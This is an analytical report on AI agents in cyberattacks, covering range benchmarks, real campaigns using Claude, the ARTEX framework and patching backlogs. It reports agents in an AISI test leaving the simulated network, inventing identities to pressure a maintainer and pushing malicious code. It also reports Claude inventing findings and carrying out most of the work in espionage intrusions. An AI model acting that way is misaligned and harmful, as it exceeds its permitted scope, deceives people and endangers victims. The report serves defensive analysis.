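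If three of Mythos Preview's first ten attempts completed all 32 steps and the average across all ten was 22, the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. Even failed attempts therefore tended to get past the middle of the attack.

The results also suggest that a few steps are much harder than the others. If each attempt went through the steps in order and every step carried the same risk of failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would complete about a fifth of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but completed none of its ten attempts, which would happen only about 9% of the time under those assumptions. Most of its attempts may have stopped at the same few obstacles. Ten attempts are too few to confirm this, and the published average step counts don't show which steps those obstacles were, which would be the most useful thing for a defender to know.

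If all 32 steps were equally likely to fail, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the share of attempts that complete the attack, from 30% to 60%. The later version of Mythos Preview may therefore have doubled its completions by making fewer mistakes or recovering from more of them, without learning any major new skill.

"Cooling Tower" is shorter but went unsolved for longer. The later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, lists an industrial range among the tests that the model had failed. A failed test may not show a lasting limit, because a later version of the same model, released under the same name, can pass it.

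Agents may also fail because testers limit how many tokens they can use. On AISI's ranges, recent models gain the most from a larger token budget. In a separate study, AISI found that raising the limit changes which tasks agents can solve and how fast the field appears to progress. Gemini 2.0 Flash had only 30 commands per puzzle, a tight limit by comparison, and with a higher limit it might have solved some of the puzzles it failed. An attacker with a large budget can keep an agent running for longer than either test allows.

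In AISI's ranges, the agent starts with access to the network and nobody defends it, so the tests leave out the two obstacles that would most often stop an intruder in a well-run company. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the ranges also had no security monitoring, and agents were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI describes the simulated networks as small and says it is adding active defences to future ranges. Until it has results from those, a completed attack shows only that an agent can take over a poorly protected network once it is inside.

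AISI also tested frontier models on its own research platform, which was not designed as a hacking exercise. One model found a five-step route that would let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. The search cost less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This supports the range results on lateral movement, with the same caveat that the attack starts from inside, since an ordinary user already has an account. It also shows that a system's owner can use this ability before an outsider can, because the owner can let an agent search the system openly and fix what it finds, while an outsider still has to get in.

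### Scenarios with staff and alarms

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a test whose targets are more like a defended organisation. Its designers study real incidents, work out the decisions the attackers faced, and build a new environment around similar ones. The scenarios stay private to keep them out of models' training data. The simulated organisations have working websites, login pages and internal documents, along with old systems and configuration mistakes. Their simulated employees, some warier than others, respond when an agent tries to deceive them, and monitoring tools react to what the agent does.

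The test is meant to measure how well a model coordinates an operation. An agent has to remember what it has learnt, choose between routes, stay within its constraints and recover when a plan fails. Irregular had found that models often did well on individual tasks but struggled to put them in sequence or repair their own mistakes. Bengio and colleagues similarly found that leading models in early 2026 had trouble recovering from basic errors during long tasks.

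That weakness has since shrunk. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. The single-skill scores had less room to rise. From Sol to Astra, network attack rose from 94% to 100%, exploitation from 85% to 100% and evasion from 51% to 52%.

If the tasks are independent, Sol's scores imply that it would complete a sequence of one network task and one exploitation task about 80% of the time, while Astra would always complete it. Astra would then complete a scenario that needs three or four such pairs about two to two and a half times as often as Sol. The actual ratio is 2.2. Better single skills could therefore be enough to explain the improvement, though Astra may also plan better.

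Results on Irregular's evasion tests hardly changed while success in the scenarios more than doubled. Either the scenarios don't depend much on avoiding detection, or their monitoring tools are easier to get past than those in the evasion tests. Irregular publishes an average for each model and doesn't separate the attempts that a defence stopped from those in which the agent got lost. It also acknowledges that simulated environments cannot fully reproduce how defenders and other people behave. The 59% therefore reflects some resistance, which AISI's ranges lack, but how much is unclear.

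*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tests an attacking agent against defending agents that can respond during the attack. The attacker gets the address of an entry point and has to discover the network behind it without maps or passwords. Unlike a fixed range, this setup can measure whether the attacker still succeeds when the target changes. The result also depends on how good the defending agents are, so a low score may reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack.

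Agents met the most realistic opposition in any of these tests by accident. In July 2026, AISI was comparing an existing range with a new one, using seven models in 122 attempts. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten attempts, agents went beyond the simulated network and took a total of 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

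In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer, who refused to accept the code. Another member of the public suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the activity within about an hour of discovering it. Their investigation found no resulting harm.

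In this incident, the agents faced real people at two stages that ranges usually leave out, winning a stranger's trust and going unnoticed, and they failed at both. AISI does not find this very reassuring, because it says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Most of the actions also belonged to one continuous effort by a single agent, so the incident provides very few independent trials. A project maintainer who reviewed code carefully and a security team that watched outgoing traffic stopped the agents, and other organisations can use both kinds of check.

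The incident also makes range scores harder to interpret. In some attempts, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Failure under those conditions doesn't show that the agent lacks a skill. AISI has since added checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

### People working with AI

A range score measures an agent working alone, but many offenders would work alongside one. Uplift trials test that case, and Rodriguez and colleagues cite one run at Meta by Wan and colleagues (2024). The 62 participants, all Meta employees and half of them experienced in offensive security, attempted one simulated attack with internet access, then another of similar difficulty with both internet access and Meta's Llama 3 405B model. Neither the novices nor the experts completed significantly more phases with the model than without it.

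Everyone worked without AI first and with it second, so practice could have improved the second result even if the model had contributed nothing. That would make the uplift look larger than it was, which does not undermine the finding of little uplift. But with 31 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The more serious problem is that the participants consulted a 2024 model, while the agents of 2026 can carry out much of an attack themselves.

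Irregular hopes to use CyScenarioBench to study how much AI models help people with little skill, reasoning that a model able to complete a whole operation can also guide a beginner through it. This is plausible, but a beginner can misunderstand the advice, mistype it or give up. Trials with people may matter less for stages that an agent completes alone, since a beginner who can start the agent would succeed as often as the agent does, unless the developer's safeguards block the attempt. Such trials would be most informative for the stages at which agents still fail, because they could show whether a person and an agent together succeed where each alone does not.

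### Hard stages and untested ones

Evading detection is most clearly the hard skill in Irregular's single-skill tests. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the company's 22 challenges at least once. It never failed in the other two areas, so both unsolved challenges must concern evasion. The score had also barely changed since the previous model. Still, two unsolved challenges are weak evidence, and the challenges test the agent against detection software. A security analyst who remembers last week's odd login may be harder to fool, or may not be watching. Companies that monitor their own networks, or the firms they hire to do it, can guard this stage, but AISI's published ranges leave it out.

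Agents also still fail against well-protected targets. Mythos Preview could take over small company networks with weak security, little monitoring and slow responses, but found no new way into a properly configured and fully patched test system (*Section 3*). Irregular likewise saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, although the model discovered several previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Yet OpenAI concluded that Astra meets its highest threshold, based on Irregular's tests and its own, which included hardened browsers and operating systems. One way to meet that threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. The two assessments can both be right if "hardened" covers targets of very different strength. For now, software makers and the people who install their updates can still make a measurable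 difference at this stage.

Long operations are becoming less of an obstacle. Some agents completed no attacks on "The Last Ones" in February 2026, but their successors completed some in April, and the scenario scores doubled between two OpenAI models. The remaining difficulty in long operations may lie in a few specific steps, and AISI and Irregular could help defenders by publishing where attempts stop.

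Other stages have no score because the tests begin too late or end too early. The tester selects the target, so the tests don't measure whether an agent would choose a victim worth attacking. AISI's two established ranges also give the agent initial access, a stage with an estimated 40% chance of failure in Murray and colleagues' ransomware model. CyScenarioBench covers some of this with its simulated employees, but the agent doesn't have to rent servers under a false name or keep a stolen login working for months.

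An attack on a range counts as complete when the agent controls the network or reaches the protected data, so these tests don't cover extortion or the cash-out. Experts estimated the costs of the 13 historical attacks for Google, and their estimates also ended at that point. Evidence about these later stages has to come mainly from people who deal with real attacks, such as incident investigators, banks and victims.

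## What intruders hand to agents and what they keep

Accounts of real intrusions cover some of what tests on simulated networks leave out, and they show which jobs people keep for themselves when they could give them to agents. In the cases published since autumn 2025, agents have done most of the work between choosing a victim and profiting from the stolen data.

### The first large campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. In the intrusions it had described earlier that summer, people directed the work throughout. The espionage group instead let several copies of Claude work through the stages of each attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work of the intrusions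 and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort.

People picked the targets, approved the move from studying a target to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen logins to go further into a network, and decided which data to take and keep. Claude needed little help between these decisions. In one example, it worked for one to four hours to find a weakness, exploit it and explore the system behind it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, it spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the operator needed five to twenty minutes.

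If the shorter human times in these examples go with the shorter model times, and the longer with the longer, people supplied only 4% or 5% of the working hours. That is less than Anthropic's estimate for the whole campaign, which also covers setup. Any such percentage depends on what one counts, because a model that sends several requests a second will account for nearly all the actions in an operation even if a person made every important decision.

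Operators' time probably didn't limit the campaign. The two jobs together took at most 30 minutes of an operator's attention per target, so one operator could have supervised them for 16 targets in an eight-hour day. The group had about 30 targets, but Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. The other targets may have had better defences, or Claude may have made mistakes. Anthropic may also have interrupted some attacks, since it banned accounts as it found them over the following ten days. Anthropic doesn't say at which stage each attempt failed, so the campaign's bottleneck is unknown.

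Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It reported logins that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check every result it claimed, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Each check also interrupts a run that could otherwise be continuous and automatic, a drawback that Demirer and colleagues describe in lawful work.

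The group seems to have passed its access to other teams for longer operations after the first round of spying. The campaign is therefore good evidence that agents could get in and collect data in 2025, but weak evidence that they could stay hidden for months.

### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

One state-sponsored group is weak evidence about ordinary offenders. Guru and colleagues studied a much broader set, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. The company's automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts. The team summarized each account's activity, identified the techniques and matched them to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations. The data exclude offenders who revealed too little for this matching and those Anthropic never noticed.

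| Purpose | Share of accounts that used AI for it |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, in any way | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malicious software | 69% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these offenders used AI to prepare attacks, and few used it to make decisions inside a victim's network. This doesn't establish that AI was little use for lateral movement, which only begins once an intruder has got in. Many of the 832 may never have got that far, and others may have used a different model or ordinary tools for this stage. The study also ended in March 2026, just before models began to complete AISI's simulated network attack, which requires lateral movement.

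Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up how threatening the user appeared, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and how much damage the activity did or could have done. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, because an attack that lacks any one of them will fail. But multiplying would give a score of zero to a user who had built working malicious software but had no known victim, and developers want to catch such users early. Because the factors are added, the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

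The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The company's better detection may explain part of this, but the mix of activities changed too. Searching for accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and automated removal of data by 6.2%, while developing capabilities fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. These changes fit a gradual move from preparing attacks to carrying them out, but they are small, and better detection of live intrusions could also have produced them.

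The 54 users who sought help with lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of this gap may exist because the scoring weights such activity heavily. Users' technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of their score, with a correlation of 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match. The median user sought help with 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues note that five years earlier, such a range might have pointed to a mature and well-resourced group.

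### Many victims and few people

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, agents carried out or coordinated the attack. The company chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show that such use jumped from 6.5% of offenders to a majority in a few months. They are more useful for learning how intruders and agents divided the work when agents did a lot of it.

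| Operation | Work that agents did | Work that people did |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage by a Russian state-linked group against more than 20 organisations | Ran deceptive email campaigns, took part in intrusions and organised the stolen data | Made each targeting decision and adjusted the automated workflows |
| Data theft by suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Explored victims' systems and copied data | Set general goals and demanded payment |
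| Espionage by a Chinese-speaking group against about 50 organisations | Studied targets, looked for software flaws and gathered public documents | Developed the system, used its results and joined in selected intrusions |
| A political campaign by one French-speaking person against 42 organisations | Studied targets, reviewed code and vetted findings | Directed the campaign and published stolen data |

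The last case is the clearest sign that labour is no longer the limit. In the spring of 2026, this person attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. They gained internal access to at least 14 of the 42 targets Anthropic tracked and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party donors and members. They also built a search service with tens of millions of records that let anyone look up, by name, people linked to a political movement.

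The campaign ran for about a month on stolen AI credentials. If all 14 entries fell within that month, the attacker got into a new organisation roughly every other day. Anthropic says a campaign on this scale would have needed many skilled operators even a year earlier. That is the company's judgement, not a measured comparison, but it seems unlikely that one person could have done this much work by hand.

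The success rate of at least one in three isn't comparable with the handful of successes among 30 targets in 2025, because political parties and think tanks are probably easier to enter than large technology companies. That rate still leaves up to 28 targets that the attacker didn't get into. More labour was available at almost no cost, so the reason was presumably something else, such as better defences or a lack of interest.

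The criminals linked to ShinyHunters also did far more work than their numbers would suggest. One of them broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, then collected access credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all of this. Anthropic observes that such operators often don't understand the systems they have entered and leave the model to find the valuable data. In 2025, the espionage group was still checking its agents' work at every important step.

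People still chose the targets in these operations, reviewed the results and made money from them. Anthropic describes these as the decisions that matter most to the people involved, which suggests that they kept them by choice. Choosing a target takes minutes, so an offender saves little time by automating it. A spy who attacks the wrong ministry may also cause trouble for a government. The Chinese-speaking group's agents, for example, studied organisations across several continents, but its operators reserved their own hands-on work for victims inside China.

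In 2025, people had to review results because Claude invented findings. By the spring of 2026, the lone political attacker had agents that vetted what other AI models reported. People still reviewed results in the cases that Anthropic describes, but agents had taken over part of the checking within months of Anthropic calling this checking an obstacle to full autonomy. To make money from an intrusion, intruders also need victims who agree to pay and services that move the payment, and agents control neither.

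Cheap labour changes which targets are worth attacking. Suppose a successful attack on a small firm would earn $5,000 and one attempt in ten succeeds, so an attempt earns $500 on average. An offender whose attempts each cost $2,000 in skilled work leaves the firm alone. If agents cut that cost to $50, each attempt makes an average profit of $450, even though the firm is no richer or less secure than before. Anthropic expects this to lead to more attacks on targets that used to be marginal.

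*ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a similar argument by Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems. Skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automatic scanning. Agents make it practical to examine even an obscure organisation closely, including the parts of its systems that its own staff have forgotten. On this view, many organisations were safe because skilled attackers were scarce, and they may not have realised it.

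Agents let intruders make many attempts, but they don't get them through every defence. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days by repeating a single approach with small changes. The same person tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic says all of them failed. Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it describes.

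### Attack software that anyone can download

The espionage group of 2025 had to build its own scaffolding, although the security tools it connected were mostly free and widely available. A year later, offenders could download the scaffolding and tools together as an agentic attack framework, which is ready-made software that lets agents carry out several stages of an intrusion. Government agencies usually call this an agentic offensive framework. Some of the intruders in Anthropic's September report used a public framework called PentAGI.

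ARTEX is the framework that has drawn the most official attention. Its developer released it in July 2026 for penetration testing, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find their weaknesses. In a notice of 13 November, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI said offenders were using it by August. The FBI says that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access (control of accounts with special powers) in under three hours, and that people with minimal technical expertise can use ARTEX to attack several organisations at once.

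The victims come from many industries. In South Korea, attackers who used ARTEX stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions. In another case, they broke into a backup service and then tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers, though the FBI doesn't say how many attempts worked. ARTEX was also reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

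The developer withdrew ARTEX in October after reports of its misuse, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition stayed in circulation. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Hacker News, a search of internet records up to 24 November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels, 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers. The withdrawal may have slowed the growth in use, but it clearly didn't put the software out of offenders' reach, because a supplier can cut off access only while offenders still depend on it.

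The FBI widened its warning on 5 December. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) presents ARTEX as one example of a broader shift to largely automated attacks, with campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors since at least October. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because an executive order requires the phrase, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

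A few days earlier, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had reported "numerous" incidents involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) urges organisations to strengthen familiar defences, because the frameworks change neither the attackers' methods nor the weaknesses they look for. CISA says the number of organisations attacked and the variety of routes intruders try have changed.

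These notices show that the attacks are real and widespread, but not how common they are. According to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026), CISA declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. The FBI named neither the government victims nor the people responsible. Without these details, nobody outside these agencies can tell what share of intrusions involves agents, or whether offenders have added agents to attacks they would have carried out anyway.

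British evidence on the trend is mixed. On 3 November, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that an unprecedented rise in incidents was coming. Experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws, as Martin reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true if offenders were mostly exploiting old weaknesses faster, or if victims took weeks to discover and report attacks.

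According to Martin, the NCSC said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. This is compatible with the FBI's claim that the frameworks let people with minimal expertise run complex operations, because the tools may all have been available before while the skill to choose and combine them was not. A framework would then increase an expert's throughput and give a beginner a new capability, a distinction that Rodriguez and colleagues draw. Neither agency has published how many of the offenders were beginners, so the size of the effect on beginners is uncertain.

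Google's evidence suggests that attackers' use of agents changed rapidly in the autumn. In September, its threat researchers described forward-looking offenders as beginning to move from simple prompts to agents (Google, *ARTEX and Friends*, 2026). By mid-November, they had reported what they called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers (Otto, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, 2026). Arghire describes both state-backed groups and criminals adopting frameworks in which several agents work together (*AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, 2026).

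Claims that an attack is the "first" of its kind need some care, because a person may still have chosen the victim. Anthropic believed that its 2025 case was the first documented cyberattack to run at scale largely without human intervention. The ransomware attack of June 2026 was called "fully agentic" although a person had picked the victim. "Fully automated" may likewise describe only how an attack was carried out, not how its target was chosen. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of the FBI's December notice, people still pick the targets and supervise the runs. If so, the division of work between people and agents has changed less since 2025 than the number of offenders who can work this way.

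### Whether staying unnoticed will stay hard

The agents in these frameworks search thoroughly, correct their failures immediately and cost little to run, but they are easy to detect. The NCSC calls their activity noisy, and Google's researchers found that the tools sacrifice stealth for speed. Evasion was also GPT-6 Astra's weakest skill in Irregular's tests, and tests and real cases rarely agree so clearly on a weakness.

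The real cases may exaggerate how noisy agents are, because investigators can describe only the intrusions that somebody noticed, and noisy ones are more likely to be noticed. A quiet intrusion by agents might stay undiscovered for months, or look like the work of a careful person when someone finally found it.

Anthropic has seen more interest in stealth in the requests that offenders make to Claude. Avoiding detection was the largest category of activity in the 832-account study. The Russian state-linked group had agents monitor whether security products recognised its malicious software and rebuild it when they did. Anthropic says that capable groups can now, at least in theory, replace their tools faster than defenders can update their detection.

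Hutchins and colleagues assumed that intruders lack the resources to keep rebuilding their tools, but this no longer holds for such a group. Software that security products don't recognise can still do things that look odd in a particular network, such as opening files that its supposed user never needs. An organisation that knows its own normal activity can notice this without having seen the tool before. Anthropic's case involves a well-resourced espionage group and mainly shows progress in evading defences that recognise known tools, so it leaves open whether agents can avoid attracting notice in a closely monitored network.

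Current frameworks may also be noisy partly because developers built many of them for authorised testing, and testers who have the owner's permission often don't need to hide. The NCSC warns that the activity may not stay easy to detect if future frameworks prioritise stealth. Some of the noise probably comes from trying many routes quickly, which is also what makes agents effective. If so, a quieter framework would have to give up some speed or thoroughness, and defenders would have more time but fewer warning signs.

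For now, speed may make stealth unnecessary. Roth points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take an important system offline can still take an hour. If defenders get the alert at the start of an intrusion and disconnect the machine an hour later, they can stop an intruder who needs three hours to reach the data, but not one who needs 30 minutes. Zorz writes that intrusions can now go from first access to data theft in minutes. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes an earlier case in which attackers used agents to plan, build and run a whole campaign of login theft in under six hours.

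Noise therefore limits an intruder only where a person or an automated system can respond in time. Collecting alerts without acting on them records the theft but doesn't stop it. The victim's security staff, or the firm it hires to watch its network, can guard this stage if they have the authority to isolate a machine without waiting for approval.

An intruder's need for stealth also depends on the crime. An extortionist has to announce the break-in to get paid, so they need to stay hidden only until the data is stolen, which may take a few hours. A spy who wants to read a ministry's messages for a year has to stay hidden throughout, and a fast, noisy agent could ruin the operation on its first day. Where defenders respond slowly, the need for stealth is already becoming less of a limit on quick theft. It is likely to limit long-term espionage for longer, although the group that Anthropic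 caught rebuilding its tools was working on that problem.

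## Finding software flaws and fixing them

To attack through a flaw that nobody else knows about, somebody has to find the flaw and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do what the attacker wants. Both jobs used to require rare skills and a lot of time. Anthropic says the two historical limits on cyber operations were the supply of working exploits and the supply of people skilled enough to use them. AI has greatly reduced the skill and time needed to find flaws and write exploits, and people now learn of new flaws faster than they can fix them.

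### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, by the American think tank CSIS, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. It also combined several flaws into single attacks. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. This programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar models.

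Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also scanned open-source projects, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) reports the progress of the resulting findings on a dashboard last updated on 2 November.

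| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm checked it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it | 6,009 |
| The project's maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| The maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

The rows don't form a single sequence, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, but they had checked only 17% of the total. Only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed findings had reached maintainers. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "confirmed" includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so some of the rest need no report. But Anthropic says it has also left many real flaws unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them.

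In May, Anthropic expected many more fixes soon, because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw's details become public, but the fixes have come slowly. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded 26,153 findings and 421 fixes around the end of August. By 2 November, Claude had produced about 11,800 more findings and maintainers had made 208 more fixes. The fix count probably misses some that maintainers released without announcing them.

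Garrity, whose employer, VulnCheck, sells data on software flaws, also doubts that the flaws are as serious as Claude's ratings imply. Among published findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, so the maintainers can have agreed with at most 56% of Claude's serious ratings. Outside firms had confirmed a similar share, 62%, in May. Anthropic's separate public ledger showed only 202 fixes when its dashboard showed 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. The security writer Bruce Schneier was also suspicious of how few flaws had a fix. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objected that outsiders have to trust Anthropic because it won't release the details.

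These objections mean that fewer flaws are urgent, but the backlog remains. If Claude exaggerates severity, people also have to spend more time deciding which findings to deal with first.

### How much of the change is new

In its review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, separates finding flaws from exploiting them. It combined about 15 security tests into one index. Most of the tests measure how well a model builds exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

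The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI knew of no public test that the leading models hadn't nearly mastered, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if a similar amount had been spent on searching with them.

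The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data, had already searched it with several AI tools before Mythos Preview reported five findings. Only one of the five was a real security flaw, and its severity was low. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's practical advantage is more that it raises fewer false alarms and rates severity more accurately. Garrity's comparison casts some doubt on the improvement in severity ratings. Fewer false alarms could matter a great deal, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so a person doesn't have to investigate it.

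Better exploits help even attackers who never find a new flaw. Releasing a fix reveals that the old version of the software has a weakness, which attackers can use against everyone who hasn't updated. A model that writes exploits faster therefore leaves defenders less time to install each update.

Attackers don't need the strongest models to do this research. According to Anthropic, the Chinese-speaking espionage group that targeted about 50 organisations used weaker Claude models to search for flaws and develop exploits around the clock, even when nobody in the group was working. Two of the group's operators were undergraduates. The group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own lab. It also produced working exploits for several families of network equipment. One line of research yielded more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

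The French-speaking attacker who targeted political parties also used Claude to exploit an undocumented flaw, and succeeded against at least four websites. A lone attacker and a group that includes students can now do work that could once take an expert months, so the ability to find flaws no longer reliably distinguishes well-resourced attackers from others.

### The defenders' queue

When a defender finds a flaw, each organisation that uses the software is no safer until someone confirms the report, the maintainers write and release a fix, and the organisation installs it.

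Maintainers were overloaded before Project Glasswing began, partly because people were sending them poor bug reports written by AI. In May, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* blames such backlogs for the closure of two programmes that paid outsiders for reporting flaws, curl's bug bounty and one run by the company HackerOne.

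Getting a fix approved can take longer than writing it. Companies that used Claude Opus 4.7 on their own software patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers have fixed in Anthropic's entire programme. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to who owns the code. A company can change its own software at once, while an open-source fix usually has to go through volunteers. The main shortage is therefore of people with the authority to change the code and enough knowledge of it to judge a proposed change.

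Reviewers can't safely speed up by checking less. In AISI's July incident, a volunteer maintainer was doing the same kind of review when they refused malicious code from an agent. More paid reviewers would help without weakening that protection. Anthropic is supporting an Open Source Security Foundation project that helps maintainers process reports. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic also plans to shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

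The last of these steps may be the slowest. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, by the American telecoms company Verizon, examines how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws on their systems, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fully fix one rose from 32 days to 43.

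Defenders did more work that year, but the number of flaws grew faster. The median organisation had 16 CISA-listed flaws to fix, up from 11. In a separate set of scanning records, organisations fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws before CISA listed them. That was 30% more than the year before, but the share of all instances fixed this early fell from 17% to 12%. Four weeks after detection, 35% of instances were still open, compared with about 45% in 2022. Because the total had grown so much, the number still open rose from 31 million to 184 million over the same period.

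Organisations' present resources may also limit how fast they can patch. In every year that Verizon examined, between 60% and 70% of instances were still open after a week, despite better tools and stricter rules.

Attackers are getting faster. Verizon reports in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that AI is helping them cut the time they need to exploit known flaws from months to hours. Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026) found that attackers begin scanning for a new flaw within 15 minutes of its announcement. Scanning only identifies possible victims, and both companies sell security services, so these figures probably describe the fastest attackers better than the typical one.

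Verizon's patching figures give a rough idea of how much this speed helps attackers. An attacker who needs four weeks to prepare an exploit finds about 35% of vulnerable installations still open, compared with 60% to 70% for one who needs a week and nearly all for one who needs a few hours. Faster exploits could almost triple the number of available targets even if defenders patched as quickly as before. This assumes that the attacker starts when organisations detect the flaw, though in practice the attacker may start earlier or later.

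### Whether intruders need new flaws

If finding flaws no longer limits attackers, the outcome depends on how fast defenders patch. Epoch AI expects that if models like Mythos Preview were widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. But easier discovery may change little for most victims, because most intruders already get in without using new flaws.

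The data on past breaches favour the second view. Exploited flaws were the most common way in, at 31% of the breaches whose starting point Verizon could classify, up from 20% a year earlier. The rest began in other ways, such as phishing or stolen passwords. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the rise came before the surge in AI-assisted searching for flaws, and slow patching is a more likely explanation for it.

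Many of the flaws that attackers exploit are old. Verizon had data on 991 flaws from CISA's list that attackers had exploited within the past year. Attackers were using nearly half of them almost every day, and 80% of that half dated from before 2024. The British NCSC likewise found nothing new among the weaknesses that frameworks such as ARTEX exploit, and Martin reports that the NCSC believes established good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. The Chinese-speaking group had its own supply of exploits but also used weak or stolen passwords to get in.

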